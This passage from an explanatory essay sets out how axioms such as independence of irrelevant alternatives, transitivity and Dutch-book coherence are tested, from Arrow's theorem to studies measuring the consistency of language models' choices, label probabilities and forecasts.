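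They treat this removal test as equivalent to Arrow's IIA, but it is stricter. Suppose a procedure copies member 1's ranking when there are three options and member 2's when there are two. It satisfies Arrow's IIA on each list of options, yet removing one of three options can reverse its ranking of the other two. A low score could therefore mean that the procedure changes its method with the number of options.

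Some violations may also be reasonable. The economist Eric Maskin has proposed a weaker axiom that also lets the group's order of A and B depend on how many options each member places between them, as a sign of how strongly the member prefers one to the other. In the Borda example, two members moved C out from between B and A, so Maskin's axiom allows the group's order to change.

### How many profiles does it take to see a cycle?

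Majority voting on each pair always passes the redraw test, but it can produce a cycle, as the first section showed. The tester therefore also needs to check whether the group's answers form a ranking.

To find the chance of a cycle, put three questions to the group: is A better than B, is B better than C, and is C better than A? Three identical answers form a cycle. Otherwise, exactly one pair of answers agrees. If any two of the answers agree with probability q, the chance of a cycle is therefore

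P = (3q − 1)/2.

A single member with a random ranking gives the same answer to two of these questions in two of the six rankings, so q is 1/3 and P, the chance of a cycle, is zero, as it should be. A majority gives the same answer to both questions slightly more often. For a very large group, *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (Mossel, 2020) derives q = 1 − arccos(−1/3)/π, or about 0.392, which makes the chance of a cycle 8.8%.

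| Members | Chance of a cycle | Random profiles for a 95% chance of seeing one | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 53 | 81 |
| 5 | 6.9% | 42 | 64 |
| Very many | 8.8% | 33 | 51 |

These figures assume that each member's ranking is random, with all six rankings equally likely. Real electorates don't fit this assumption, and cycles can be much rarer when members largely agree. A tester who has only real profiles may need many more of them.

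### Quantitative versions of Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem states that, with three or more options, a procedure that satisfies IIA, respects unanimous preferences and never cycles must be a dictatorship, meaning that it always copies one member's ranking. Mossel gives a short proof that also shows a tester how to construct a cycle. Suppose that, for some votes by the others, member 1 can tip the group's choice between A and B, and that, for some votes by the others, member 2 can tip its choice between B and C. The tester combines these two sets of votes in one profile and fills in the votes between C and A as follows:

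- Member 1's answer to "is C better than A?" is the opposite of their answer about B and C.
- Everyone else's answer is the opposite of their own answer about A and B.

No member's answers can then form a cycle, however members 1 and 2 cast their tipping votes. Those votes also don't affect the group's answer about C and A, so the tester can set them to make all three group answers match, which forms a cycle.

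The theorem guarantees only that at least one profile produces a cycle. With 20 members, that could be one profile in 3.7 quadrillion, and random testing would almost certainly miss it. Quantitative versions of the theorem show that cycles can be this rare only if the procedure is close to one that never cycles.

Kalai (2002), in *A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and arrow's theorem*, gave a formula for the chance that the group's answers form a ranking. From it, O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, derive a simple bound for procedures that treat the three questions alike. Let w be the sum, over all members, of the squared correlation between the group's answer and that member's. The chance of a cycle is then at least

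(2/9) × (1 − w).

Only a dictatorship, or a procedure that always reverses one member's ranking, has w = 1. If all members of a large group have equal influence, w is at most about 0.64, so the procedure cycles on at least 8.1% of random profiles. No such procedure can cycle much less often than majority voting. Testing 36 random profiles is enough for a 95% chance of finding a cycle in any of them.

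Kalai's theorem covers three options and procedures that are equally likely to rank each pair either way. If such a procedure cycles with probability below ε, it differs from a dictatorship on a fraction of profiles that is at most a constant times ε. *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (Mossel, 2009) extended the result to any number of options and every procedure that satisfies IIA. This required a complete list of the procedures that satisfy IIA and never cycle, all of which sort the options into blocks whose order is fixed in advance. The procedure follows one member's ranking or its reverse within a block of three or more options, and can use any voting method within a block of two. For example, a committee that always puts C last and chooses between A and B by majority vote never cycles.

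Mossel proved that if a procedure satisfies IIA and is not close to anything on this list, it cycles at a rate that does not shrink as members are added. Drawing random profiles and looking for cycles therefore works as a test for groups of any size. But Mossel's lower bound on that rate is tiny, on the order of exp(−C/ε²¹) for a procedure at distance ε from the list, where C is a constant.

Keller (2010), in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, raised the bound to a constant times (ε/k²)³ for k options and showed that the cube is essentially unavoidable. Procedures that show this always rank A above B, and rank A above C and C above B unless a very large majority disagrees. A cycle therefore requires very large majorities for both C over A and B over C. If each occurs in 1% of profiles, the procedure is about 1% away from one that never cycles, but in a large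 group only about one profile in 300,000 produces a cycle. A tester would need about 900,000 random profiles for a 95% chance of seeing a cycle. Keller warns that the constant in the theorem is extremely low, so a tester cannot use the theorem to decide how many profiles to use.

These theorems allow occasional cycles but assume that IIA holds exactly. *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem* (2009) raises the reverse question of whether a procedure that never cycles and isn't a dictatorship could satisfy IIA on most profiles.

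### Judgements and the AND test

Some groups combine yes-or-no judgements instead of rankings. Suppose three judges must decide whether a contract existed and whether the defendant broke it. The defendant is liable only if both answers are yes.

| | Was there a contract? | Was it broken? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
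| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge is consistent, but the majority's answers are not. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues (2019), in *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation*, study a test for such failures:

1. Draw random answers x and y, one from each member, to two questions.
2. For each member, work out the answer to "are both true?", written x ∧ y.
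3. Submit all three sets of answers to the procedure f, and check whether f(x ∧ y) = f(x) ∧ f(y).

Majority voting fails this check 9.4% of the time with three judges and 25% of the time in a large group. In such a group, the majority answers yes to both separate questions a quarter of the time, but it almost always answers no to the combined question because only about a quarter of members answer yes to it. At the 25% failure rate, eleven random checks are enough for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

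The only procedures that never fail are those that always give the same answer and "oligarchies", which answer yes exactly when every member of some fixed set does. Filmus and colleagues prove that a procedure that rarely fails must be close to one of these, however many members the group has. Ilan Nehama had earlier proved that the distance is at most a constant times (nε)^(1/3) for n members and a failure rate of ε. With 1,000 members and a failure rate of 0.1%, nε is 1, so that bound is of little use.

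The AND test resembles a much older one by Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, the linearity test, which replaces "are both true?" with "is exactly one true?". The procedures that always pass are the parity rules, which answer yes when an odd number of members of some fixed set do. If a procedure passes with probability at least 1 − ε, it differs from some parity rule on at most a share ε of inputs. O'Donnell and Tan give a short proof. Code yes and no as −1 and 1, and let c(S) be the average product of the procedure's answer and the answer of the parity rule for set S. Then

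chance of passing = 1/2 + 1/2 × (sum of c(S)³ over all sets S).

The squares of the c(S) sum to 1, so the sum of their cubes can't exceed the largest c(S). If a procedure passes with probability 1 − ε, some c(S) is therefore at least 1 − 2ε, and the procedure disagrees with that parity rule on at most a fraction ε of inputs. This holds for any number of members. If a procedure disagrees with every parity rule on at least 1% of inputs, 299 checks (897 queries) will detect this with at least 95% probability.

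This proof does not carry over to the AND test because it relies on recovering y from x and the answer to "is exactly one true?" The answer to "are both true?" does not always reveal y, since it is no whenever a member's answer to x is no. Filmus and colleagues instead hold x fixed and average f(x ∧ y) over random y, which turns each yes in x into a no half the time. If f nearly always passes, the average must be close to f(x) multiplied by a constant. Averaging over these random changes weakens any pattern that depends on many members at once, so a yes-or-no rule that stays nearly proportional to its average must depend almost entirely on a few members. The number of these members depends on the accuracy required, but not on the size of the group. The problem then reduces to finding the exact solutions for that small set. Large oligarchies also fit this result, because they are almost indistinguishable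 from a rule that always answers no. An oligarchy of ten members, for example, answers yes to one random input in 1,024.

The result also confirmed that a simple test for dictatorship works. Parnas, Ron and Samorodnitsky had proposed checking that a procedure answers yes half the time and passes the AND test, but they could not prove this was enough. It is enough because an oligarchy of k members answers yes with probability 1/2^k, which is one half only when k is 1.

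A moderately high pass rate, such as 80%, is much less informative about how the group decides. Chase, Filmus and colleagues (2021) found in *Approximate Polymorphisms* that a procedure must have some correlation with a parity rule if its pass rate is above about 81.5%, but may have almost none if the rate is lower.

*Approximate Polymorphisms of Predicates* (Alekseev and Filmus, 2025) proves a general theorem that covers the linearity test, the AND test and Arrow's theorem. The theorem applies to any fixed logical condition on a set of yes-or-no answers, and its guarantee again does not depend on the number of members, but the failure rate it guarantees is far too small to help plan a test.

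The theorem also has to allow the procedure to use different rules for different questions. Alekseev and Filmus show why with the question "is at least one false?", for which only dictatorships always pass. Suppose a procedure answers yes only if members 1 and 2 both do, unless more than 60% of the group answers yes, in which case a yes from either member is enough. In a large group, random answers to the original questions are about 50% yes and answers to the combined question are about 75% yes, so the procedure almost always uses the first rule for the originals and the second for the combination. Used this way, the two rules always give consistent results, so the procedure passes nearly every check even though it is not close to a dictatorship. Changing the share of yes answers in the random inputs could reveal the switch.

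### Neural networks as voting rules

Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2024), in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, applied axiom tests to neural networks that take a profile and return one or more winners. They trained three kinds of network on examples from plurality, the Borda count and the Copeland rule, which picks the option that wins the most pairwise majority votes. The networks usually picked the right winners but often violated neutrality, which requires that renaming the options changes only the winners' names. One network trained on plurality gave the wrong result for only 4.6% of profiles, but its neutrality score was 19.5 percentage points below that of plurality itself, which always satisfies the axiom.

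The two figures are not directly comparable, because a profile passed the neutrality test only if the network gave the right result under all 50 random renamings. If the network made independent errors 4.6% of the time, about 90% of profiles would fail at least one of the 50 checks. The observed failure rate was much lower, which suggests that the errors were concentrated in certain profiles, perhaps close contests. Training on renamed copies of examples did not reliably improve neutrality more than training on the same number of new examples. Averaging the network's outputs over every renaming guarantees neutrality and takes only 120 runs with five options.

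To test independence, the researchers used a version of the redraw test that checks winners. For each pair of a winner and a loser, they built 256 new profiles that kept every voter's order of those two options, and checked that the loser never became a winner. The table shows the share of 400 random profiles that passed.

| Rule | Profiles that passed |
|---|---|
| Copeland | 28.0% |
| Plurality | 28.5% |
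| Borda | 37.2% |
| Best network trained on axioms | 41.2% |
| Stable Voting, a recent rule based on pairwise majorities | 43.0% |

The Copeland rule scores poorly even though it uses only pairwise majorities, which satisfy Arrow's IIA. Choosing a winner from those majorities makes the result depend on other pairs.

The network in the table learned without examples from any existing rule. Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained it to choose at least one winner, to elect any option that beats every other by majority, and to avoid options that every voter ranks below some other option. Its design guaranteed equal treatment of voters and options. It was not trained for independence, yet it scored about as well as the best existing rules. With 400 profiles, each percentage has a margin of error of about five points, so the test does not clearly separate the top three. Compared with each known rule,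 the network chose a different set of winners in at least 9% of profiles, so it was not simply copying one of them.

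## What have such tests found in AI systems?

In their October 2026 test of Jev, Rajput and colleagues planned for most of the problems described so far. They pre-registered five hypotheses and tested them with 299,463 calls to the model, which cost $6.79 in total.

### One extra label

Jev had to label short texts. Two sets contained user requests, which it sorted by what the user wanted. One had 77 possible labels, all about banking, and the other had 150. A third set, the control, contained news stories on four topics.

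For each of 2,500 texts, the researchers offered Jev the correct label and the wrong label it had rated highest in a preliminary run, first alone and then with a third label. They analyzed the odds only for the 647 texts where both labels had received at least 5% in the preliminary run. Jev reports probabilities in steps of 0.01, so the ratio between two labels' probabilities is unreliable when one is close to zero.

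They measured the odds on a logarithmic scale:

L = ln(P(correct label) / P(rival)),

adding 0.005 to each probability to avoid dividing by zero. The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. A shift of 0.2 nats multiplies or divides the odds by 1.22, a shift of 0.52 by 1.68, and a shift of 1 by 2.72. If Luce's IIA holds, L stays the same whatever the third label is.

Jev's answers vary, so L would change a little even if the third label had no effect. The researchers therefore measured every list twice. If two measurements of the same list differ by n, then n²/2 is, on average, the variance of one measurement. Subtracting the variances of both lists from the squared shift leaves, on average, the square of the true shift:

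(measured shift)² − (n₂² + n₃²)/2,

where n₂ comes from the two-label list and n₃ from the three-label list. Averaging this over all texts and taking the square root gives the typical systematic shift. If the measured shifts were 0.30 nats and the noise 0.15, for example, the systematic part would be about 0.26.

| Added label | Typical shift in nats (banking / other requests) | Average shift (positive means towards the correct label) | Probability it took (banking) |
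|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated news topic | 0.20 / 0.23 | +0.05 | 0.1% |
| A random label from the same set | 0.20 / 0.21 | +0.03 | 0.1% |
| A label similar to the correct one | 0.31 / 0.26 | +0.01 | 1.0% |
| A label similar to the rival | 0.32 / 0.24 | +0.10 | 1.3% |
| A clone: a paraphrase of the rival | 0.52 / 0.43 | +0.36 | 10.4% |

All ten typical shifts were statistically significant, and the run-to-run noise was 0.15 to 0.17 nats. The first row is the clearest evidence against Luce's IIA, because the news topic received almost no probability and still changed the odds between the other two labels. A label similar to the correct one also changed the odds on individual texts, but in both directions, so the average shift was close to zero.

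Adding a label similar to the rival took probability from the rival, which helped the correct label. The camera poll in the first section showed the opposite effect, with camera B gaining when the pollsters added the similar but inferior camera C.

The effect on Jev's top answer was much smaller. Adding a label other than a clone changed the top answer for 5–6% of all the banking texts, compared with 1% when the researchers repeated the query unchanged, and accuracy hardly changed. The shifts matter more to a company that acts on the probabilities, since a shift of 0.3 nats can turn a reported 70% into 63% or 76%.

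### Clones and long lists

If the clone were a perfect substitute for the rival, Luce's formula would give both the same probability, as with the two buses, and the correct label would fall from an average of 66% to 49%. Under elimination by aspects, Tversky's theory that people narrow down a menu one feature at a time, the correct label would keep its 66% and the rival and its clone would split the rest equally. Jev matched neither prediction, giving 64% to the correct label, 24% to the original rival and 12% to the clone. For a quarter of the texts, it scored the clone higher than the original wording.

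On these averages, neither original label became more likely to be chosen after the addition, so the result is compatible with regularity, the weaker condition that every mixture of rankings satisfies. The researchers leave a proper test of regularity for future work.

The distortion grew steadily with the length of the list. When the labels came from unrelated subjects, the typical shift was 0.26 nats for four labels, 0.68 for 32 and 1.02 for 255. When they came from the same subject where possible, it reached 0.80. The unrelated labels on the longest list received only 6.8% of the probability in total, but they reduced Jev's accuracy from 85.3% to 81.4%. A shift of one nat can turn a reported 70% into 46% or 86%, so a threshold that works for one list may fail badly for another.

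### A repair and its cost

Jev can also answer yes/no questions, and questions asked in the same call do not affect each other. Adding up to 128 unrelated questions changed the average probability of the correct label by less than 0.0006. The researchers therefore asked a separate yes/no question about each label. This almost eliminated the dependence on other labels, and the typical shift never exceeded 0.02 nats.

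However, picking the label with the highest "yes" probability gave the correct answer 8.7 percentage points less often than having Jev choose from a list. With 128 labels, the gap was almost 16 points. The researchers advise using the list to pick an answer and the yes/no questions to get scores that can be compared between calls.

Two other models provide a comparison for Jev's result. Kev-4B scores each label separately and then scales the scores to add up to one, so it should satisfy Luce's IIA almost by design. Its typical shifts were 0.01 to 0.03 nats. Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a general language model that reads the whole list in its prompt, had shifts of 0.70 to 1.10 nats.

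But satisfying Luce's IIA did not guarantee better answers in this task. Kev-4B lost the most accuracy on long lists. On the texts where the two main labels were in contention, adding unrelated labels to bring the list to 255 reduced its accuracy from 74.7% to 57.8%, while Jev's fell from 72.9% to 62.7%.

The study tested only one version of Jev on one kind of task, using labels without descriptions. No human reviewed the materials. A language model drafted the paraphrases, and another check by a language model found that four of 300 "similar" labels might also have been correct answers. The authors work at a firm called AltSlate Labs, and the paper has no statement of interests. They offer the pre-registration and raw data only on request. None of these limitations obviously explains the shifts, which appeared with every kind of added label and in all three sets of texts.

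### The same list in a different order

Rajput and colleagues averaged over different orders to cancel the effect of position. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured that effect. It tested two versions of Jev, twelve models that imitate it and six general language models on 1,700 exam questions, each with four to 32 options. Each system answered every question eight times with the options in their original order, and once in each of eight orders (the original, its reverse and six random ones).

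The table shows how many of the questions that a system answered correctly the first time it then got wrong at least once.

| System | Same order every time | Different orders |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, two versions | 9% | 27–28% |
| Twelve imitations of Jev | 0–1.3% | 23–64% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 32% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42% | 48% |

The imitations almost always gave the same answer when a query was repeated, but their answers often depended on the order. Repeating the same query would not have revealed this. The last two models were unreliable even when nothing changed, and reordering made them only slightly less reliable. The other four language models, among them GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, kept more of their correct answers under reordering than Jev did.

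Reversing the order of the options changed Jev 1.14's answers from right to wrong on 113 questions, from wrong to right on 120, and from one wrong answer to another on 176. Jev's overall accuracy varied by less than two percentage points between orders because the gains offset the losses.

In the labelling study, by contrast, Jev showed almost no average preference for the first of two labels. The two results are compatible, since changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. The exam questions were also much harder for Jev. In the hardest group, it later got wrong more than half of the questions it had first answered correctly.

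### Twelve models and a choice of portfolios

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested several axioms on the same twelve language models. They asked each model to choose between investment portfolios described by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. The researchers read the probability of each letter directly for the seven open models and mostly estimated it from 20 to 50 repeated answers for the five closed ones.

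When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model always gave it the higher probability. The table gives other results for six of the models, on scales where 1 means no violations.

| Model | Transitivity | Luce's IIA | Equal treatment of identical options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.836 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.802 | 0.000 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.000 |
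| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.072 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.009 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.122 | 0.000 |

To test transitivity, the researchers took triples in which the first two answers formed a chain and counted how often the third agreed with them. A model that answered at random would score 0.5. The questions were fairly easy, because one portfolio was plainly better in a third of the comparisons.

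To test Luce's IIA, they added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. If this shifted the log-odds between the original two by D nats, the score was

2 / (1 + e^|D|).

If every menu shifted by the same amount, Llama's score of 0.920 would correspond to a shift of about 0.16 nats, and Gemma 4's score of 0.122 would correspond to about 2.7 nats. By the same conversion, Jev's typical shifts of 0.20 to 0.52 nats would correspond to scores of 0.90 to 0.75, but the tasks are too different for a fair ranking.

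The IIA scores partly reflect how strong a model's preferences are. Of the twelve models, Llama 3.1 (8B) responded least to differences between portfolios and Gemma 4 responded most. When Buchanan and Foster trained three versions of the Llama model to have the same attitude to risk but preferences of strength 1, 2 and 4, their IIA scores were 0.95, 0.86 and 0.50. A nearly indifferent model therefore has an advantage. Unlike the measure in the Jev study, the IIA score also does not correct for sampling noise, so chance alone would lower a perfectly consistent closed model's score below 1.

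The last column comes from menus that listed the same portfolio twice, as A and as B. A consistent model would give each letter half the probability, but most models gave nearly all of it to one letter. Buchanan and Foster argue that favoring one letter has no economic consequence because the portfolio is the same either way.

The researchers' further tests of the seven open models suggest that position matters more when neither portfolio is plainly better. When one was plainly better, no model chose the same position after the two were swapped. Position decided the choice 14% of the time when one portfolio offered a higher return at a higher risk, and 42% of the time when the researchers had matched the portfolios for overall value.

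Training can make a model's choices depend less on the position of an option or on a third option. Buchanan and Foster trained two versions of Llama to have chosen attitudes to risk, and penalised both kinds of dependence. Both versions then scored about 0.99 for treating identical options equally. One reached 0.95 for independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), but the other, more risk-averse version scored 0.80, lower than the original model.

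### Axioms of expected utility

A system that maximizes expected utility gives each outcome a value, weights it by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. Four axioms about lotteries, one of them transitivity, together guarantee that such values exist. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested language models on all four. The other three are:

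- **Completeness:** the system can compare any two options. The researchers counted a violation if a model called the options incomparable or changed its answer when they swapped the order.
- **Continuity:** the system is offered a sure $20 or a gamble between $30 and $10. As the chance of $30 rises from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, its choice should switch only once.
- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not reverse the system's preference between them.

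To test this independence axiom, the tester changes the lotteries themselves instead of adding an option to the menu, so the axiom is not a form of IIA despite its name.

Across several model families, models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than those that did not. Tak and colleagues conclude that using non-reasoning models in economic settings is "fundamentally ungrounded". That seems too strong, because the models in the portfolio study also answered without reasoning, yet their choices were nearly always transitive.

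The results differ partly because the tests measure different things. Tak and colleagues' completeness test also penalizes sensitivity to order, which the portfolio study averaged out before testing transitivity. In their continuity and independence tests, they prompted the model to maximize its monetary gain, so a failure may reflect a mistake in arithmetic or in following instructions rather than unstable preferences.

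It can also be unclear whether an answer expresses a preference. In one example, researchers asked Qwen3-4B to choose between $20 and $30. In its written reasoning, the model concluded that an AI cannot receive money, so it should answer "Indifferent", but its final answer was $30.

Larger and newer models did better in other studies. Andrews reports that Mazeika and colleagues found in 2025 that larger models largely satisfied the expected-utility axioms, though some had unappealing goals. In 2023, Hagendorff and colleagues found that later generations of models departed less from rational choice than earlier ones.

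### Budgets and personas

The first GARP tests of language models produced very high scores. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues (2023), a different team from the Chen and colleagues cited above, gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in four areas: risky investments, payments over time, sharing with others, and food. Its average CCEI was above 0.997 in every area, higher than people score in comparable experiments.

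These tests used two goods and fairly few budgets. Andrews considers them powerful enough for their purpose but expects richer tests to find more violations. Adding goods alone would not help, because random buyers pass more easily as the number of goods grows. A tester can cheaply collect far more purchases from an AI system than from a person.

Wen (2025) later found that giving models personas such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced their compliance with GARP. Andrews suggests fixing one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that role, since an economist and a biotechnologist may want different things. Seror (2024) extended the tests to moral choices and found that different models chose differently.

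### Dutch books

A system can also be inconsistent in the probabilities it states. Suppose it gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance. Someone could charge it 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't, collecting $1.10 and paying out $1 either way. A set of bets that guarantees a profit in this way is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that the stated probabilities of finitely many events fit some probability distribution if and only if no Dutch book exists.

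Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use this theorem to measure inconsistency. Let p(i) be the probability the model states for event i, and let b(i) be the bettor's stake on it, with a negative stake for a bet against the event. The bet returns b(i) × (1 − p(i)) if the event happens and −b(i) × p(i) if it does not. A computer then finds the stakes that

maximize the total profit in the worst possible outcome,

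subject to the sizes of the stakes adding up to at most 1. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The answer is zero exactly when the probabilities are consistent. The check needs no knowledge of what actually happened, so it works even for events in the distant future.

In one example, a model estimated a stock's return on the next trading day. It gave a 40.00% chance to one range, 38.33% to the range next to it and 81.67% to the two combined, although the parts add up to only 78.33%. A bettor who stakes one third on each part and one third against the combination is guaranteed a profit of 0.0111 per unit staked.

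This number also measures the distance from consistency, which is the smallest amount by which the probabilities must be allowed to move to fit together. In the example, raising both parts by 1.11 percentage points and lowering the combination by the same amount removes the contradiction.

Andrews and Sarkar used 100 stock-date pairs from late 2025. For each pair, they showed fifteen models the stock's previous 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next return would fall in a given range. Four basic ranges can form 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, and the researchers asked about each event in a separate session. Including the variations below, they collected 365,100 answers.

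GPT-OSS-120B was the most consistent model, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.0021, and Mistral Small 3.2 was the least, with 0.199. To become consistent, GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities needed to move by about 0.2 percentage points and Mistral Small 3.2's by about 20. Rounding to four decimal places could explain at most 0.00005. More consistent models also tended to make more accurate forecasts, but the models differed much less in accuracy than in consistency.

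Questions with closer logical links produced more inconsistency. Adding questions about two stocks jointly raised the guaranteed profit from GPT-OSS-120B's answers by 0.0024. Adding questions can never reduce this profit, so the researchers also compared sets of equal size. The sets with closer links still gave more profit, by 0.0010 for questions about two stocks and 0.0021 for questions about two days.

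When the researchers instead put all 14 basic questions in one query, the inconsistency in GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities almost disappeared. Averaging five separate answers to each question helped only a little, because the model gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases. Its inconsistency was therefore mostly systematic rather than random. The researchers chose this model for the detailed experiments partly because early trials had suggested it was unusually consistent, so other models may respond differently.

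A model's predictions can also be inconsistent over time. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's current prediction with the average, under its own forecasts, of the predictions it would make after seeing new data. If the two differ, bets placed at different times can form a Dutch book against the model. In the paper's experiments with approximate statistical models, such gaps changed which data the models selected to learn from, but how much harm those changes did depended mainly on how accurate the predictions were.

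### Language models as judges

Developers often use language models to judge the answers of other models, either by comparing two answers or by scoring each one alone. In the experiment by Tripathi and colleagues described earlier, rewriting the losing answers reversed about 35% of the comparisons but only 9% of the preferences implied by separate scores. A larger model did not help, as a Llama judge with 70 billion parameters reversed its comparisons slightly more often than one with 3 billion.

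In another test, the researchers used pairs of answers that followed the instructions equally well and differed only in style. Judge models gave both answers the same score in 85–93% of pairs, depending on the judge, when scoring them separately, but declared a tie in only 2–7% when comparing them directly. Showing a judge model two answers together seems to make it respond to differences it was instructed to ignore.

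These experiments changed an answer instead of adding one, so they do not test IIA directly. Tripathi and colleagues warn that judgements from comparisons can also be intransitive, and that the ranking of several answers can depend on which others are in the set. Scoring each answer alone prevents that dependence, much as Jev's yes/no questions do, but it can miss small differences in quality that a comparison would reveal.

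### Why do the verdicts differ?

One reason is that transitivity depends only on which option a model favours in each pair, while Luce's IIA also depends on how strongly the model favours it. If a model picks a over b 95% of the time, then after a shift of 2.7 nats towards b, a still gets about 56% of the picks that go to one of the two. A model like Gemma 4 can therefore fail Luce's IIA badly and still make transitive choices that rarely change when the menu does.

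The wording of the question can matter as much as the choice of model. Buchanan and Foster repeated their tests on the open models with the same portfolios but two other versions of the prompt. Ministral 3 (8B) scored 0.994 for transitivity with the original wording but 0.893 when a compact list replaced the sentences. The same change raised its score for treating identical options equally from 0.09 to 0.72.

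Even irrelevant remarks can have a large effect. Andrews and Sarkar added a note from the person asking for the forecast, and most of the seven notes they tried made GPT-OSS-120B less consistent, including one about having had coffee that morning. The largest increases in inconsistency were about tenfold. A note with a gut feeling that the probability was around 70% was among the worst, probably because it pulled every answer towards 70%, even for events that cannot both happen.

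Context that might be relevant also changes choices. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked twelve models to choose between a standard product and a more expensive, better one. Some prompts suggested buying for pleasure, for example as a treat, and others suggested a practical purchase. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to pick the expensive product when the prompt suggested pleasure. Within each context, however, they responded sensibly to price and quality. A tester who mixed the two kinds of prompt could therefore record many more contradictions than one who used a single kind.

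The evidence on reasoning is mixed. Reasoning improved compliance in Tak and colleagues' tests. But when Buchanan and Foster asked four open models to explain their reasoning before choosing, the effect of position grew in all four. Even relative to the strength of the models' preferences, it grew by a factor of 1.6 to 3.2. Sun and colleagues found that reasoning did not reliably reduce the influence of context and sometimes increased it.

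These results may arise because reasoning helps most when the question has an answer that a model can work out, as when the prompt says to maximize money. When the choice depends on taste, there is nothing to calculate, and a model's reasoning may only produce arguments for whichever option was already more likely to be chosen because of its position or context.

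## When is a failed test not a sign of irrationality?

A failed test shows that a system's choices conflict with an axiom under the tester's description of the options. Whether those choices were also bad depends on the system's goal. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, gives the example of a guest at a tea party who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. She takes the small slice when offered a small and a medium one, but the medium slice when a large one is also offered. This violates contraction consistency, because she picks the medium slice from the larger menu but not from the smaller one. But both choices help her get as much cake as she can without seeming greedy.

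Sen concludes that the idea of purely internal consistency is "essentially confused". Unlike two statements, which can contradict each other on their own, two choices conflict only if we assume something about the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Sen also defended this view in *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?* (2012).

A tester who knows the norm can still test the guest. Bossert and Suzumura suggest listing the options that the norm forbids on each menu, then checking whether one ranking explains the picks from the permitted options. In the arrow method described earlier, the tester draws arrows only to permitted options. The pair of slices then produces no arrow, because the norm forbids the medium slice, and the menu of three produces one from medium to small, so the guest passes. She would fail if she also took the small slice from a menu of small,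 medium and extra-large, because no ranking can put small and medium each above the other.

The tester has to write down the norm before seeing the picks. Otherwise, any record would pass, since the tester could declare that the norm forbade every option except the one the system picked.

### Menus that carry information

In 1957, Luce and Howard Raiffa described a diner who enters a modest restaurant in an unfamiliar city. The waiter offers salmon at $2.50 or steak at $4.00. The diner would order steak in a first-rate restaurant, but he has doubts about this one and orders salmon. The waiter then returns and says the kitchen also serves fried snails and frog's legs. The diner detests both, but he switches to steak because he believes only good restaurants serve such dishes.

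The diner's tastes are the same, and only his estimate of the steak has changed. A tester can check this explanation by making the menu uninformative. If the diner knows that a coin toss decided whether the waiter would mention the frog's legs, he learns nothing about the kitchen from hearing about them. If he still switches to steak, a changed estimate of the steak doesn't explain the switch.

Some of the shifts in the labelling study of Jev might have occurred because an added label gave information about the others. For example, a list that contains both "card payment" and "declined card payment" suggests that the first label excludes declined payments. But adding an unrelated news topic also shifted Jev's odds, even though it gives no such information about the banking labels.

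### Indifference, incomplete preferences and changing tastes

A system that finds a and b equally good may pick a from {a,b} and b from {a,b,c}. Balakrishnan, Ok and Ortoleva (2021), in *Inferential Choice Theory*, point out that a tester sees only one pick at a time, whereas WARP for such a system applies to the whole set of options it finds acceptable. They infer that set from repeated choices, counting an option as acceptable if the system picks it at least λ times as often as the option it picks most often from the same menu. The tester sets λ between 0 and 1.

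The result can depend on the choice of λ. For example, a system might pick a 60% of the time and b 40% of the time from {a,b}, but pick a 35%, b 55% and c 10% of the time from {a,b,c}.

| λ | Acceptable from {a,b} | Acceptable from {a,b,c} | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | a and b | a and b | Satisfies WARP and contraction consistency |
| 0.65 | a and b | b | Violates WARP only |
| 1 | a | b | Violates both |

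With real data, Balakrishnan and colleagues keep an option in the set unless a statistical test shows that its probability is below the threshold. They applied the method to 26 people from Tversky's gambling experiment and its later repetition. For some settings, violations of WARP were less pronounced than Tversky's original analysis had suggested, though still significant.

Incomplete preferences can also produce a cycle. Suppose someone cannot compare a teaching job with a nursing job, even when the teaching job pays slightly more. She picks nursing over the better-paid teaching job, the ordinary teaching job over nursing, and the better-paid teaching job over the ordinary one. These picks form a cycle, but none of them goes against her preferences, because her only preference is for more pay in the same job. The cycle appears because the tester reads every pick as a preference.

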